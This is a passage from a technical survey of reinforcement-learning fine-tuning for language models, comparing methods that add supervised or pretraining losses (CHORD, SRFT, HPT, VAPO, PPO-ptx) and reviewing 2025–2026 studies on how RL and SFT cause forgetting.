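The usual two-stage recipe is the special case in which $\mu$ drops from 1 to 0 in a single step. One version of CHORD instead lowers $\mu$ gradually from 0.9 to 0.05 over the first 200 updates, then holds it there. Fixed values of 0.5 and 0.1 did worse than this schedule, and a fixed value could do worse than GRPO alone. A fixed value of 0.02 did less harm but also helped less, with no significant gain over GRPO.

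The other version keeps $\mu$ at 0.1 and weights every token of the expert's solution by

$$\phi=p(1-p)$$

where $p$ is the probability that the model currently gives the token. An ordinary supervised loss pushes up a token's logit, its raw score before conversion to a probability, with a force of $1-p$. Expert tokens that the model finds almost impossible therefore have the strongest effect, and these are the ones most likely to disrupt its existing way of reasoning. A simpler remedy weights each token by $p$ alone, an approximation to the importance weights that reinforcement learning uses for text from another model. If each weight counts as a constant when the program computes the gradient, the pushes are:

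| Model's probability for the expert's token | Ordinary SFT, $1-p$ | Weighted by $p$ | Weighted by $p(1-p)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.081 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.0099 | 0.0001 |

The two remedies treat unlikely tokens almost identically, but CHORD also nearly stops reinforcing tokens the model is already sure of. Zhang and colleagues found that weighting by $p$ alone made entropy collapse. Entropy measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over possible tokens, and a model with very low entropy keeps producing the same answers and has little new to learn from.

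The token weights also make the supervised term at least four times weaker, because $\phi$ never exceeds 0.25. The benefit might come from this smaller coefficient rather than the choice of tokens. The run with $\mu$ fixed at 0.02 is evidence against this, since its supervised term was similarly weak and it barely improved on GRPO.

For the main comparison, the researchers used 5,000 expert solutions and a separate 20,000 problems for reinforcement learning, with no KL penalty. AMC and AIME are American mathematics competitions, and MMLU-Pro contains exam questions from 14 subject categories:

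| Training | AMC | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MMLU-Pro | Average length of mathematics answers, in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 43.8 | 11.7 | 6.7 | 24.7 | 659 |
| GRPO alone | 52.1 | 13.2 | 8.5 | 45.8 | 1,423 |
| Best SFT model, then GRPO | 58.4 | 17.1 | 16.3 | 51.3 | 4,830 |
| CHORD, decaying $\mu$ | 60.8 | 18.1 | 17.9 | 43.3 | 6,081 |
| CHORD, token weights | 62.5 | 18.2 | 17.2 | 56.2 | 2,444 |

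The expert's solutions averaged 6,132 tokens. With a decaying $\mu$, the model's answers were almost exactly as long by the end of training, which fits the argument that the supervised term determines which answer the model gives when several earn the same reward. The token weights let the model learn from the expert without becoming as verbose.

Of the benchmarks here, MMLU-Pro comes closest to testing old skills. With a decaying $\mu$, CHORD beat GRPO on the mathematics questions by 64.0 to 57.9 but trailed it on biology (43.4 to 58.6) and psychology (32.0 to 44.7). Training on worked mathematics solutions evidently did not protect performance in those two subjects, and it seems to have prevented some of the gains that GRPO made in them. None of the methods in the table lowered the overall score, but the starting model's score of 24.7 is a poor baseline. That model scored only 11.7 on law,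 about what guessing among ten options would give. The prompt asked for the number of the chosen option in a box, so much of the later improvement may come from learning that format.

Each year's AIME has 30 problems, so one problem is worth 3.3 points. CHORD leads the two-stage recipe by less than that on both exams. Its lead over GRPO alone on AIME 2025 is more convincing, at nearly three problems.

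Zhang and colleagues also tried other token weights in shorter runs:

| Weight on the expert's tokens | AMC 2023 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No expert data (GRPO alone) | 55.0 | 12.6 | 7.3 |
| $p(1-p)$ | 59.7 | 14.0 | 14.2 |
| Only the 5% of tokens with the highest entropy | 58.8 | 17.2 | 13.8 |
| $p$, with clipping above 0.4 | 55.0 | 13.9 | 12.0 |
| More weight on unlikely tokens (focal loss) | 34.4 | 3.8 | 4.2 |

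The clearest result is in the last row, where emphasizing the tokens to which the model gave the lowest probability produced an AIME 2024 score about a third of GRPO's. Training on only the most uncertain 5% of tokens did about as well as CHORD's own formula, so the exact formula matters less than limiting training on tokens with very high or very low probability.

The expert's style can matter as much as its ability. In tool-calling experiments with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, the two-stage recipe scored 76.1 with solutions from DeepSeek-R1 and 77.7 with solutions from Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a weaker expert that writes more like the Llama model. GRPO alone, without expert data, scored 77.1, so using the stronger expert's data lowered the score. CHORD with token weights scored almost the same with either expert, 78.5 and 78.3.

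### Disputed gains from other weighting rules

Fu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *SRFT*, set the supervised weight from the model's entropy $H$:

$$w_{\text{SFT}}=0.5\,e^{-H}$$

The weight on the supervised loss is 0.5 when the model is certain and falls to 0.18 at an entropy of 1, on the theory that this loss disrupts an uncertain model more. Training started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model without instruction training, and used DeepSeek-R1's solutions to 46,000 problems both in the supervised loss and as extra answers in the GRPO group. The average score on five mathematics tests was 59.1. Replacing the rule with a constant weight of 1 lowered it to 55.1. But a constant of 1 is at least twice any weight the rule can produce, so this ablation changes the size of the weight as well as removing its dependence on entropy. A constant of 0.3 might have done as well as the rule.

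Lv and colleagues' method, HPT, instead switches between supervised loss and reinforcement learning. The model attempts each problem eight times. If no attempt succeeds, the update uses the supervised loss on an expert solution, and otherwise it uses reinforcement learning. For a Llama model, they raised the threshold to two successes out of eight. The supervised loss thus applies mainly to problems where GRPO would provide no learning signal.

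They compared HPT with their own version of SRFT, whose code wasn't public. Averaging their scores over the five tests that Fu and colleagues used allows a comparison between the two papers:

| Method, all from Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Fu and colleagues | Lv and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO alone | 49.3 | 48.9 |
| SFT, then GRPO | 54.5 | 51.5 |
| LUFFY (expert solutions in the GRPO group, no supervised loss) | 55.5 | 55.3 |
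| SRFT | 59.1 | 49.9 |
| HPT | – | 58.9 |

The papers agree closely on GRPO and LUFFY, so differences in testing can't explain the nine-point gap in their SRFT results. Either the reimplementation missed something important or the method depends heavily on details that the SRFT paper leaves out. By Fu and colleagues' own figure, SRFT performs as well as HPT, whereas in the reimplementation its entropy rule adds about one point to GRPO.

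Lv and colleagues also take their results as a sign that HPT reduces forgetting. Of 500 mathematics problems, HPT solved 58 that GRPO missed, and GRPO solved 15 that HPT missed. But this only compares two trained models. Measuring forgetting would require testing them on problems that the starting model could solve.

On tool calling, Zhang and colleagues found that SRFT scored 73.6, below GRPO's 77.1. They attribute this to SRFT being designed for base models, whereas their model had already learned a settled way of answering. When they held $\mu$ at 0.1, the reward of a base model rose steadily, but an instruction-trained model became unstable. This difference would also explain why Fu and colleagues got good results in an early experiment by adding the two losses with equal weight, while Zhang and colleagues found fixed weights harmful. InstructGPT's successors are nearly all instruction-trained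 by the time reinforcement learning starts, so Zhang and colleagues' finding is more relevant to them.

By 2026 the plain sum was being used as a baseline. *From Off-Policy to On-Policy* (2026), which studies agents that operate graphical interfaces, uses GRPO plus a supervised loss with $\mu=1$ as one baseline and computes that loss only for expert tasks in the current batch. *Off-Context GRPO* (2026) drops the supervised loss. It gives the model extra guidance on hard problems, then reweights the resulting answers so that training still aims at performance without the guidance. This provides successful solutions to train on without an expert's text to imitate.

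### Hand-picked samples in Kimi K2

The Chinese company Moonshot AI came closer to the original purpose of PPO-ptx with its model Kimi K2. According to the Kimi K2 report of July 2025, the developers selected high-quality samples by hand and added a "PTX loss" on them to the reinforcement learning objective, to keep the model from forgetting valuable data or overfitting to its reinforcement learning tasks. The reinforcement learning method isn't PPO, since it minimizes a squared error that ties the change in an answer's log-probability to how far its reward exceeds the average for the same prompt.

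Random pretraining text protects rare skills poorly, and selecting examples by hand addresses this. A developer who knows that a rare skill matters can raise its share of the text from 0.01% to 1% and so protect it a hundred times as strongly. But skills that nobody thought to include lose even the weak protection that random text would give them. A small collection also repeats more often during a long run, which risks the kind of overfitting that Zhang and colleagues saw with 5,000 expert solutions.

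Moonshot credits the loss with better generalization across a broader range of domains, but its report gives no ablation, so this is the developer's judgment rather than a measured effect. The objective in the company's Kimi K2.5 report of February 2026 has no such term, but the developers may still have used the loss, since a published formula can leave out auxiliary losses.

### The model's own correct answers in VAPO

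A supervised loss needs no outside text at all if the model supplies the answers. Yue, Yuan and colleagues at ByteDance (2025), in *VAPO*, added a positive-example loss to PPO for a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, along with six other changes, among them a higher upper clipping limit and pretraining of the value function. The program collects the sampled answers that a checker has judged correct and computes

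$$L=L_{\text{PPO}}-\frac{\mu}{N^{+}}\sum_{\text{correct answers}}\ \sum_t\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t),\qquad \mu=0.1$$

where $N^{+}$ is the number of tokens in correct answers. The purpose is to get more out of correct answers when they are rare. No old text enters the loss, so it protects earlier skills only by accident.

Its effect resembles a larger advantage for correct answers. Let $N$ be the number of tokens in all the sampled answers. PPO averages over all $N$, and at the first update on a new batch every ratio $\rho_t$ equals 1, so a token from a correct answer contributes

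$$\frac{1}{N}\left(A_t+\mu\,\frac{N}{N^{+}}\right)\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)$$

to the direction of the update. The loss has added $\mu N/N^{+}$ to the advantage. If half the tokens belong to correct answers, the addition is 0.2. If only 10% do, it is 1, and at 1% it is 10. The fewer correct answers the model finds, the harder the loss pushes on each of them.

The addition differs from a true advantage in two ways. It ignores the value function, so it raises the probability of even the missteps in an answer that came out right. It also isn't clipped. Suppose a token has an advantage of 0.5 and 20% of the tokens are in correct answers, so that the addition is also 0.5. In VAPO, PPO stops raising the token's probability once its ratio exceeds 1.28, but the positive-example loss keeps raising it with the full weight of 0.5.

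The missing clipping probably matters more than the extra weight. Averaged over many samples, and leaving aside differences in answer length, the gradient of the positive-example loss at the first update equals the gradient of the model's success rate $f$ divided by $f$:

$$\frac{1}{f}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{1}_{\text{correct}}\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]=\frac{\nabla_\theta f}{f}$$

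Reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for a correct answer already follows $\nabla_\theta f$. The supervised loss therefore lengthens the step in the same direction and adds some noise, and Adam-type optimizers largely cancel a change in step length. The two gradients differ in direction in later updates on the same batch, when clipping removes part of the PPO gradient. VAPO samples 8,192 answers at a time and uses minibatches of 512. If the minibatches are counted in answers, this gives 16 updates per pass over the batch, which is enough for clipping to take effect.

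Removing the positive-example loss lowered VAPO's score on AIME 2024 from 60 to 54, or almost two problems out of 30. Three runs of the full method all scored 60 or 61, so the drop is probably not due to chance, provided that runs without the loss vary as little.

Fu and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion about the same kind of answer. They point out that with rewards of +1 and −1, the ordinary reinforcement learning loss already splits into a term that raises the log-likelihood of correct answers and one that lowers it for wrong answers. VAPO in effect strengthens the first term, whereas their method, SRFT, weakens it with a weight of $0.1\,e^{H}$, which is 0.27 at an entropy of 1. They wanted to slow the loss of entropy that comes from repeatedly reinforcing the model's own successes, and restoring the weight to 1 lowered their average score from 59.1 to 56.2. Both results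 can hold, since SRFT also trained on thousands of expert solutions, while VAPO used no supervised data and depended on the few correct answers the model found.

Yue and colleagues report that entropy stayed stable in VAPO, though it ended lower than in DAPO, a rival method without a value function, and they saw little harm from this. Gong, Yi and colleagues (2026) did not reproduce this stability in *Segmental Advantage Estimation*. They had no public code to work from, so they built their own version for the much smaller Qwen3-4B, including the positive-example loss. Its scores rose quickly at first, then leveled off after about 200 updates while entropy fell too fast. An unclipped loss that raises the probability of answers the model already gives would have this effect, and the smaller model's answers may have been less varied to begin with.

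Gong and colleagues then kept only VAPO's rule for adapting the advantage estimate to answer length, matched every other setting to their own method, and got better results than with the full recipe. That change removed the positive-example loss along with several other parts of VAPO, so we can't tell which of them caused the plateau. Running the same 4B model with only that loss removed would settle whether the loss helps a large model and hurts a small one, or whether the fault lay elsewhere in the reimplementation.

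## Whether reinforcement learning forgets enough to need the extra term

PPO damaged GPT-3's reading comprehension and translation, and OpenAI added the pretraining term in 2022 to repair them. In most experiments from 2025 and 2026, reinforcement learning did little damage of this kind, and supervised fine-tuning did far more. If that holds generally, few developers need the term.

### The case that on-policy training protects old skills

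Reinforcement learning uses on-policy data, which is text sampled from the model being trained. An update on this data only reweights answers that the model already gives with some probability. Supervised training can pull the model toward answers it would almost never have written.

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, tested whether this affects forgetting. They trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on mathematics problems, chemistry questions or software tool use. They trained some models with SFT, using solutions from DeepSeek-R1 for mathematics and GPT-4o for chemistry, and others with GRPO, using a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure and no KL penalty. They measured forgetting on six unrelated benchmarks, including HellaSwag, TruthfulQA, MMLU and HumanEval. They also trained a 7B robot-control model to pick up a can, then checked whether it could still open and close drawers.

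More training usually brings both more learning and more forgetting, so comparing single runs can mislead. Shenfeld and colleagues therefore trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best tradeoffs that reinforcement learning and SFT could reach. As accuracy on the new task rose, scores on earlier tasks barely changed with reinforcement learning but fell with SFT. They fell most sharply in mathematics, where even small gains on the new task came with large losses on earlier ones.

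To find out what predicts forgetting, the researchers used a small network that they could train hundreds of times. It first learned to recognize handwritten digits and clothing, then trained further on the digits alone. Any label of the right parity counted as correct, so 8 was an accepted label for a 4. The forward KL from the starting network, measured on the digits, explained 96% of the variation in how much the network forgot about clothing, whichever method had trained it. Reverse KL explained 93%, and measures of change in the weights or activations explained between 34% and 58%. In the language models, KL explained 71%.

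In this small setting, SFT even forgot less than reinforcement learning with GRPO when the researchers chose correct labels that kept the network as close as possible to its starting point. Forgetting evidently depends more on the distribution a model ends up with than on the algorithm used to train it.

Reinforcement learning tends to end up close to the starting model, as a small example shows. Suppose the starting model gives two correct answers probabilities of 0.4 and 0.1, and wrong answers the remaining 0.5. Rewarding correctness removes the wrong answers but keeps the ratio between the correct ones, so they end at 0.8 and 0.2. Supervised training on an expert who always writes the rarer correct answer instead raises that answer's probability to 1. Both models are now always right, but the reverse KL from the starting model is 0.69 after reinforcement learning and 2.3 after supervised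 training.

Shenfeld and colleagues prove, for an idealized class of models, that policy gradient methods converge to the perfect solution closest to the start. Its distance follows from their proof:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi^{*}\,\|\,\pi_0)=-\log p$$

where $p$ is the probability that the starting model $\pi_0$ answers correctly. A task the model already solves half the time requires a shift of 0.69, and a task it solves 1% of the time requires 4.6. Reinforcement learning thus stays close to the start only if the model is already fairly good at the task. The proof also requires a reward that is either 0 or 1, which InstructGPT's reward model did not provide.

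### Which part of reinforcement learning gives the protection

In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the several differences between GRPO and SFT. They trained instruction-tuned Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on one of three tasks: following instructions with checkable requirements (IFEval), answering exam questions (MMLU), or reaching a target number by arithmetic (Countdown). They then tested each model on the other two tasks, on harder mathematics and on two safety benchmarks. The SFT data were correct answers from a 70B Llama model. For the two larger models, the table gives the points gained on the target task, then the average points lost elsewhere. A negative loss is an improvement.

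| Model and target task | SFT | REINFORCE | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, IFEval | 25.2 / 27.8 | 17.8 / 7.7 | 18.4 / 3.4 |
| Llama 8B, MMLU | 11.1 / 38.5 | 8.6 / −0.1 | 14.6 / −0.2 |
| Llama 8B, Countdown | 25.5 / 36.4 | 7.5 / −0.8 | 60.4 / −0.5 |
| Qwen 7B, IFEval | 24.2 / 5.6 | 5.7 / 2.9 | 17.0 / 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, MMLU | 9.4 / 14.6 | 6.4 / −0.6 | 8.4 / 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, Countdown | 10.4 / 29.2 | 11.9 / −0.1 | 29.2 / −0.3 |

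REINFORCE is an older algorithm that uses the raw reward, whereas GRPO compares answers to the same prompt. Models trained with REINFORCE forgot far less than models trained with SFT, so GRPO's comparison can't be the main protection against forgetting. The comparison may still help a little, since on IFEval the REINFORCE models learned less than the GRPO models and forgot more.

Removing GRPO's KL penalty, which had a $\beta$ of 0.05, also made little difference, except for Llama models trained on IFEval. The exception matters because IFEval is the task most like InstructGPT's, and the 8B Llama model forgot the most when trained on it with GRPO.

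That leaves on-policy data as the explanation, which an experiment in *RL's Razor* also supports. Shenfeld and colleagues trained a model on its own correct answers with a weight of 1 and ignored its wrong ones, which is equivalent to using VAPO's positive-example loss alone. The model forgot as little as it did with GRPO. When it instead learned from right and wrong answers written by other models, it forgot about as much as with SFT. This suggests that CHORD and similar methods, which mix expert solutions into reinforcement learning, carry a risk of forgetting that VAPO's loss does not.

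The answers also have to be resampled as the model changes. Chen and colleagues sampled five answers per prompt from the starting model, kept the correct ones and trained on them for two epochs. The 1B Llama model trained this way on MMLU lost 34.6 points on other tasks, against 0.3 with GRPO. In theory the method should have been nearly ideal, because correct answers sampled from the starting model follow exactly the distribution closest to that model among those that are always correct. But a few answers per prompt probably represent that distribution poorly. The loss keeps falling as the model memorizes those answers, which takes it far from where it started. Sampling new answers at the start of each epoch removed most of the forgetting, with much less computation than sampling at every step.

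KL predicted forgetting less well in these experiments. Across models, methods and tasks, its correlation with the points lost was 0.52, so it accounted for about 27% of the variation. With GRPO on Countdown, the 1B Llama model reached a KL of 70.6 from its starting point and lost no points. The same model reached a KL of only 39.3 in the MMLU run where it lost 34.6 points. Countdown answers may be longer, which would inflate a KL summed over tokens, but in that case KL values can't be compared directly across tasks. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) also concludes that the KL of a model's outputs doesn't fully predict forgetting. In that study, reinforcement learning preserved more of a 3B Qwen model's internal circuits than SFT did, but the model learned the new task more slowly.

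### Learning rate as a rival explanation

Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026), in *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, dispute that on-policy data deserves the credit for limiting forgetting. They studied distillation, in which a small student model learns to match a larger teacher's probabilities at every token. Either model can write the training text, so the researchers could switch between on-policy data (written by the student) and off-policy data (written by the teacher) without changing anything else. At a learning rate of 1 × 10⁻⁵, average scores on seven unrelated benchmarks changed by at most 1.3 points. At 5 × 10⁻⁵, they fell by 11.2 to 14.0 points. Which model wrote the text mattered much less, and in a finer sweep on Countdown, the teacher's text caused slightly less forgetting in nearly every comparison.

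Distillation has no reward, and in these experiments the training target was the teacher's probabilities, regardless of who wrote the text. The result therefore fits the view that the distribution a model is trained toward determines what it forgets. It conflicts more directly with Chen and colleagues' finding that a lower learning rate reduced SFT's forgetting but kept the model from reaching the same accuracy, even with more epochs. Piskorz and colleagues lost almost no accuracy at the lower rate when they trained with forward KL. This may be because their students were trained on the teacher's probability for every possible token, which provides much more information than a single written answer.

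Learning rate probably doesn't explain InstructGPT's performance losses. OpenAI's plain PPO runs on the 1.3B and 6B models diverged at learning rates above 8.05 × 10⁻⁶, while the reinforcement learning runs in *RL's Razor* used 1 × 10⁻⁵ to 5 × 10⁻⁵ and caused little forgetting. Rates for different models are only roughly comparable, but if higher rates explained the losses, the *RL's Razor* runs should have caused more forgetting.

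Another remedy is replay, which mixes pretraining data into fine-tuning. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) reports that replay greatly reduces forgetting in both base and instruction-tuned models and permits high learning rates that would otherwise do harm. OpenAI's pretraining term had a similar effect in PPO.

### The two-mode theory

In theory, training with reverse KL should cause more forgetting than training with forward KL, because reverse KL lets a model drop whole kinds of output. Chen and colleagues tested this with bell curves, one for old knowledge and one for the new task. When the model was a single curve, reverse KL did cause slightly more forgetting. When the model had a separate curve for each, reverse KL moved the new curve into place and left the old one almost unchanged, while forward KL took probability away from the old one. Reverse KL also began to cause forgetting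 once the new curve had to move further.

Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training*, turned this picture into theorems. Let $w$ be the share of the model's probability on the old mode, and $\alpha$ the share it ought to keep. The simplest case is one where the two modes never produce the same output and the model already represents each correctly. SFT on new data alone then minimizes

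$$\mathrm{KL}(\text{new}\,\|\,\text{model})=\log\frac{1}{1-w}$$

and reinforcement learning toward a target that includes the old mode minimizes

$$\mathrm{KL}(\text{model}\,\|\,\text{target})=w\log\frac{w}{\alpha}+(1-w)\log\frac{1-w}{1-\alpha}$$

With $\alpha=0.5$ the two losses favor opposite outcomes:

| Share on the old mode, $w$ | SFT on new data | RL toward the target |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0 |
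| 0.1 | 0.11 | 0.37 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.69 |

SFT drives the old mode's share of probability to zero because its training data contains only new outputs, and any probability left on the old mode lowers the likelihood of that data. This happens however well the model represents the old mode.

The second theorem covers damage to the old mode itself. If the modes are bell curves $\delta$ standard deviations apart, reinforcement learning pushes on a correct old mode with a strength that shrinks roughly as $\exp(-\delta^2/8)$. This factor is 0.14 at 4 standard deviations and 0.0003 at 8, so skills that overlap with the new task are at greater risk of damage than distant ones.

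The comparison is uneven because the target for reinforcement learning includes the old mode, which the SFT data lacks. Forward KL toward the same target would also be lowest at $w=0.5$, so the old mode survives with either direction of KL because the target contains it.

Whether a real target contains the old behavior depends on the reward and on $\beta$. At OpenAI's $\beta$ of 0.02, if a new behavior earns one point more reward than an old one on the same prompt, the target gives the old one essentially no probability. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan find that the same thing can happen in TTT-Discover, a method that trains a model while it searches for a solution to one hard problem. If the KL penalty is too weak, all the probability can collapse onto the mode with the higher reward. The theory also uses a single distribution over outputs, with no prompts. A language model can keep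 French and chat apart by context, so forgetting French means drifting on French text, and the theory can't represent that.

### Replay in the theory and in PPO-ptx

Replay changes the optimum of SFT. If 10% of the data comes from the old mode, the optimal weight $w$ on that mode rises from 0 to 0.1.

For reinforcement learning, Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan use replay only to prevent batches that happen to contain no old samples. Suppose the old mode's share has fallen to 1%. A batch of 64 samples from the model then has a 53% chance of containing no old samples, in which case the update reflects only the new behavior. If each sample instead has a 10% chance of coming from the old data, the chance of such a batch drops to 0.06%. The researchers then multiply each sample's contribution by its probability under the model divided by its probability under the mixture. These importance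 weights cancel the oversampling, so the average gradient is the same as without replay. The weights never exceed 1.11 in this example, so they add little noise.

PPO-ptx has no such weights. It adds a forward KL divergence on old text, which changes the objective. In the case without overlap, suppose we add a forward KL toward the old mode with the same weight as the reverse KL. With $\alpha=0.5$, the optimal share for the old mode rises from 0.5 to 0.78. If the reward has pushed $\alpha$ down to 0.001, the optimal share rises from 0.001 to about 0.18. The added term can therefore preserve a behavior that the reward would have nearly eliminated, which importance-weighted replay can't do. But it also raises the old mode's share too far when the target was already right. The theorem that replay leaves the reinforcement learning optimum unchanged is therefore not evidence that PPO-ptx is redundant.

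### Reinforcement learning that does forget

The protection weakens when a model learns several tasks in a row. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, trained models that read both images and text on five tasks in sequence: medical questions, navigation, mathematics, puzzles and financial charts. They chose recent datasets, arguing that earlier studies had made forgetting look mild by using old tasks that a model might already have seen, or a narrow range of them. These are the average accuracies of a 4B Qwen model over the five tasks:

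| Training | Just after learning each task | At the end of the sequence | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 62.8 | 40.3 | −22.5 |
| GRPO without a KL penalty | 59.3 | 48.5 | −10.9 |
| GRPO with a KL penalty | 58.7 | 52.2 | −6.5 |
| GSPO (a variant of GRPO) | 70.1 | 55.9 | −14.1 |
| CPO (their method) | 69.7 | 67.3 | −2.4 |

GRPO caused about half as much forgetting as SFT, which is still a lot. Both methods also weakened skills the model had before the training sequence, lowering its average on 11 general benchmarks from 59.5 to 53.1 with GRPO and to 44.9 with SFT.

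Luo and colleagues blame a mismatch in the KL penalty, which covers prompts from the current task although forgetting is drift on earlier ones. They prove that the drop in an old task's average reward is at most

$$B\,\sqrt{\tfrac{H}{2}\,\overline{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\text{old}}\,\|\,\pi_{\text{new}})}$$

where $B$ is the range of the reward, $H$ the maximum answer length in tokens, and $\overline{\mathrm{KL}}$ the average divergence per token on the old task's prompts. With answers of up to 1,000 tokens, a divergence of only 0.0001 per token allows a drop of 22% of the reward's range. The bound is a worst case, but it identifies the quantity to control. PPO's penalty uses different prompts and the opposite direction of KL. The pretraining term in PPO-ptx is closer on both counts, since it is a forward KL on text from outside the training prompts.

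Luo and colleagues go further, saying that the ordinary penalty fails to reduce forgetting. Across their three model sizes it did not consistently improve final accuracy, but in the 4B model it reduced the accuracy lost to forgetting from 10.9 points to 6.5 and lowered initial learning by less than a point. A penalty on the wrong prompts can evidently help when the tasks have enough in common.

The paper's method, CPO, needs no old data. It finds the weights that moved most during earlier tasks and penalizes later changes to them. Applying the penalty to randomly chosen weights gave a final accuracy of 56.2, about the same as GSPO without protection, so the benefit came from protecting the weights that had moved most. The 4B comparison includes no replay method, so it can't show whether something like PPO-ptx would have done as well.

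Training on a sequence of tasks doesn't always cause forgetting. *Simple Recipe Works* (2026) reports that robot-control models forgot little when they learned one task after another by reinforcement learning, but did forget when trained with SFT instead.

### Why a hundredfold penalty did not repair GPT-3's scores

Reading comprehension in the 1.3B model did not fully recover even under OpenAI's strongest KL penalty, a $\beta$ of 2.0. If the rewards of GPT-3's own answers follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, Lambert's formula puts the ideal model at a KL of only $1/(2\beta^2)$, or 0.125, from GPT-3 on customers' prompts. *RL's Razor* would predict almost no forgetting at that distance, because it links a small KL on the training task to little forgetting.

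The supervised stage seems unlikely to have caused the damage at this size, because the 1.3B model in Ouyang and colleagues' longer run still scored above GPT-3 when reinforcement learning began. The drop in scores therefore came during reinforcement learning, unless the KL experiment started from a different kind of checkpoint.

There is more support for the explanation that the model drifts on text the prompts never sample. The language models in *RL's Razor* had no KL penalty, so a small KL was a sign that training had changed the model little overall. Shenfeld and colleagues checked this on random Wikipedia paragraphs. The similarity of the model's internal representations to the starting model's was 0.94 after reinforcement learning and 0.56 after SFT, where 1 means no change. With a penalty, a small KL is no longer such a sign, because the penalty limits divergence only on the training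 prompts. Luo and colleagues' bound also supports this explanation, as does their finding that CPO kept the divergence on earlier tasks well below GSPO's. But nobody has published the corresponding measurement for InstructGPT, which would be GPT-3's divergence from the penalized model on reading-comprehension prompts.

This explanation is also incomplete, because a penalty strong enough to stop the model from learning should stop most side effects too, as it did in the two-parameter toy model. Something else, perhaps noise in the penalty, may have kept changing OpenAI's model, but that is conjecture.

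### Why PPO forgot in 2022 and GRPO mostly did not in 2025

The type of reward may explain why plain PPO did so much damage. When answers are simply right or wrong, GRPO's gradient vanishes once all the answers to a prompt are right. A reward model can nearly always score some other answer higher, so training keeps pushing the model toward higher scores, some of which are the reward model's mistakes. The closest perfect solution described in *RL's Razor* is then to always give the single highest-scoring answer, which may be extremely improbable under the starting model. This too is conjecture, since none of the studies here compares the two kinds of reward under otherwise equal conditions. The type of reward also can't explain why the penalty failed, because at a $\beta$ of 2.0 the reward hardly affects the model.

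A weaker starting model is another possible explanation, but the evidence on size is mixed. In 2022, Anthropic's two largest models showed no alignment tax, while OpenAI's largest model showed the most. Shenfeld and colleagues repeated their chemistry experiment with models of 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters and found the same tradeoff at every size, but only for SFT. The later studies also started from models already trained to follow instructions and measured losses from that point, whereas OpenAI measured them from raw GPT-3.

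The choice of tests accounts for part of the contrast. *RL's Razor* and the InstructGPT paper both use HellaSwag and TruthfulQA. In the InstructGPT paper, plain PPO lowered HellaSwag scores only slightly and raised TruthfulQA scores. On these two tests alone, PPO would have looked nearly harmless in 2022 too. The large losses were in reading comprehension and translation, and neither *RL's Razor* nor *Retaining by Doing* tested translation.

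## Why many later pipelines left the term out

By 2026, few published recipes included the pretraining term. Lambert lists it among the extra tools that developers of some prominent models used to control training, whereas most RLHF implementations use a KL penalty. Lambert writes that many such tools appear in one model's report and are gone from the next, because developers add them to stabilize an experimental setup that they can later simplify. This general pattern doesn't explain why developers dropped the pretraining term in particular.

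### Who left it out

Two recipes came to omit the term in different ways. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2024) rebuilds OpenAI's 2020 system for summarizing Reddit posts and maximizes the reward minus a KL penalty. The original system predates PPO-ptx, so it had no pretraining term to copy. *Mellum 2 Technical Report* (Kojic, Bondyrev and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding model that the software company JetBrains trained from scratch. Its last stage uses a variant of GRPO, and the printed loss contains neither a KL penalty nor a likelihood term.

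| Recipe | Algorithm | KL penalty | Added likelihood term | Circumstances of the omission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT (2022) | PPO | Yes | On pretraining text | – |
| Anthropic's assistant (2022) | PPO | Yes, very weak | None | The largest models showed no alignment tax |
| Zheng and colleagues (2023) | PPO | Yes | On pretraining text, as an option | – |
| Qwen (2023) | PPO | Yes | On pretraining text | – |
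| InternLM2 (2024) | PPO | Yes | On pretraining text | – |
| Huang and colleagues (2024) | PPO | Yes | None in the objective | Reproduced a design older than PPO-ptx |
| Kimi K2 (2025) | Squared-error objective | Built into the objective | On hand-picked samples | – |
| Mellum 2 (2026) | GRPO variant | None | None in the printed loss | No reason given |

The absence of a pretraining or supervised loss from a published formula is weak evidence that training didn't use one, because developers can leave auxiliary losses out of the formula, as Moonshot may have done for Kimi K2.5.

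Researchers have said they avoid replay because it takes extra compute, they lack access to the pretraining data, or a KL penalty is enough. Other explanations are inferred from how the recipes changed: developers mix old data into earlier stages, newer algorithms were introduced without the term, and the usual tests would not detect the damage from omitting it.

### Cost and access to data

*Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* gives two practical objections to the term. The pretraining data of most models isn't public, and replaying it takes extra computation and complicates the program. The term doubled OpenAI's training time, which supports the objection about computation.

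The pretraining term would probably take a smaller share of the compute now than it did in OpenAI's runs. If the pretraining examples filled the context, each of OpenAI's updates used about a million tokens of pretraining text and at most 64,000 tokens of answers. Reasoning models write much longer answers. An update on 512 answers of 5,000 tokens each processes 2.6 million answer tokens, and OpenAI's 512 pretraining examples would add only 40% to that. If generating the answers takes as long as training on them, the whole run becomes about 20% longer. Longer answers don't require more pretraining examples, because the noise in the pretraining gradient depends on how many of those examples each update uses.

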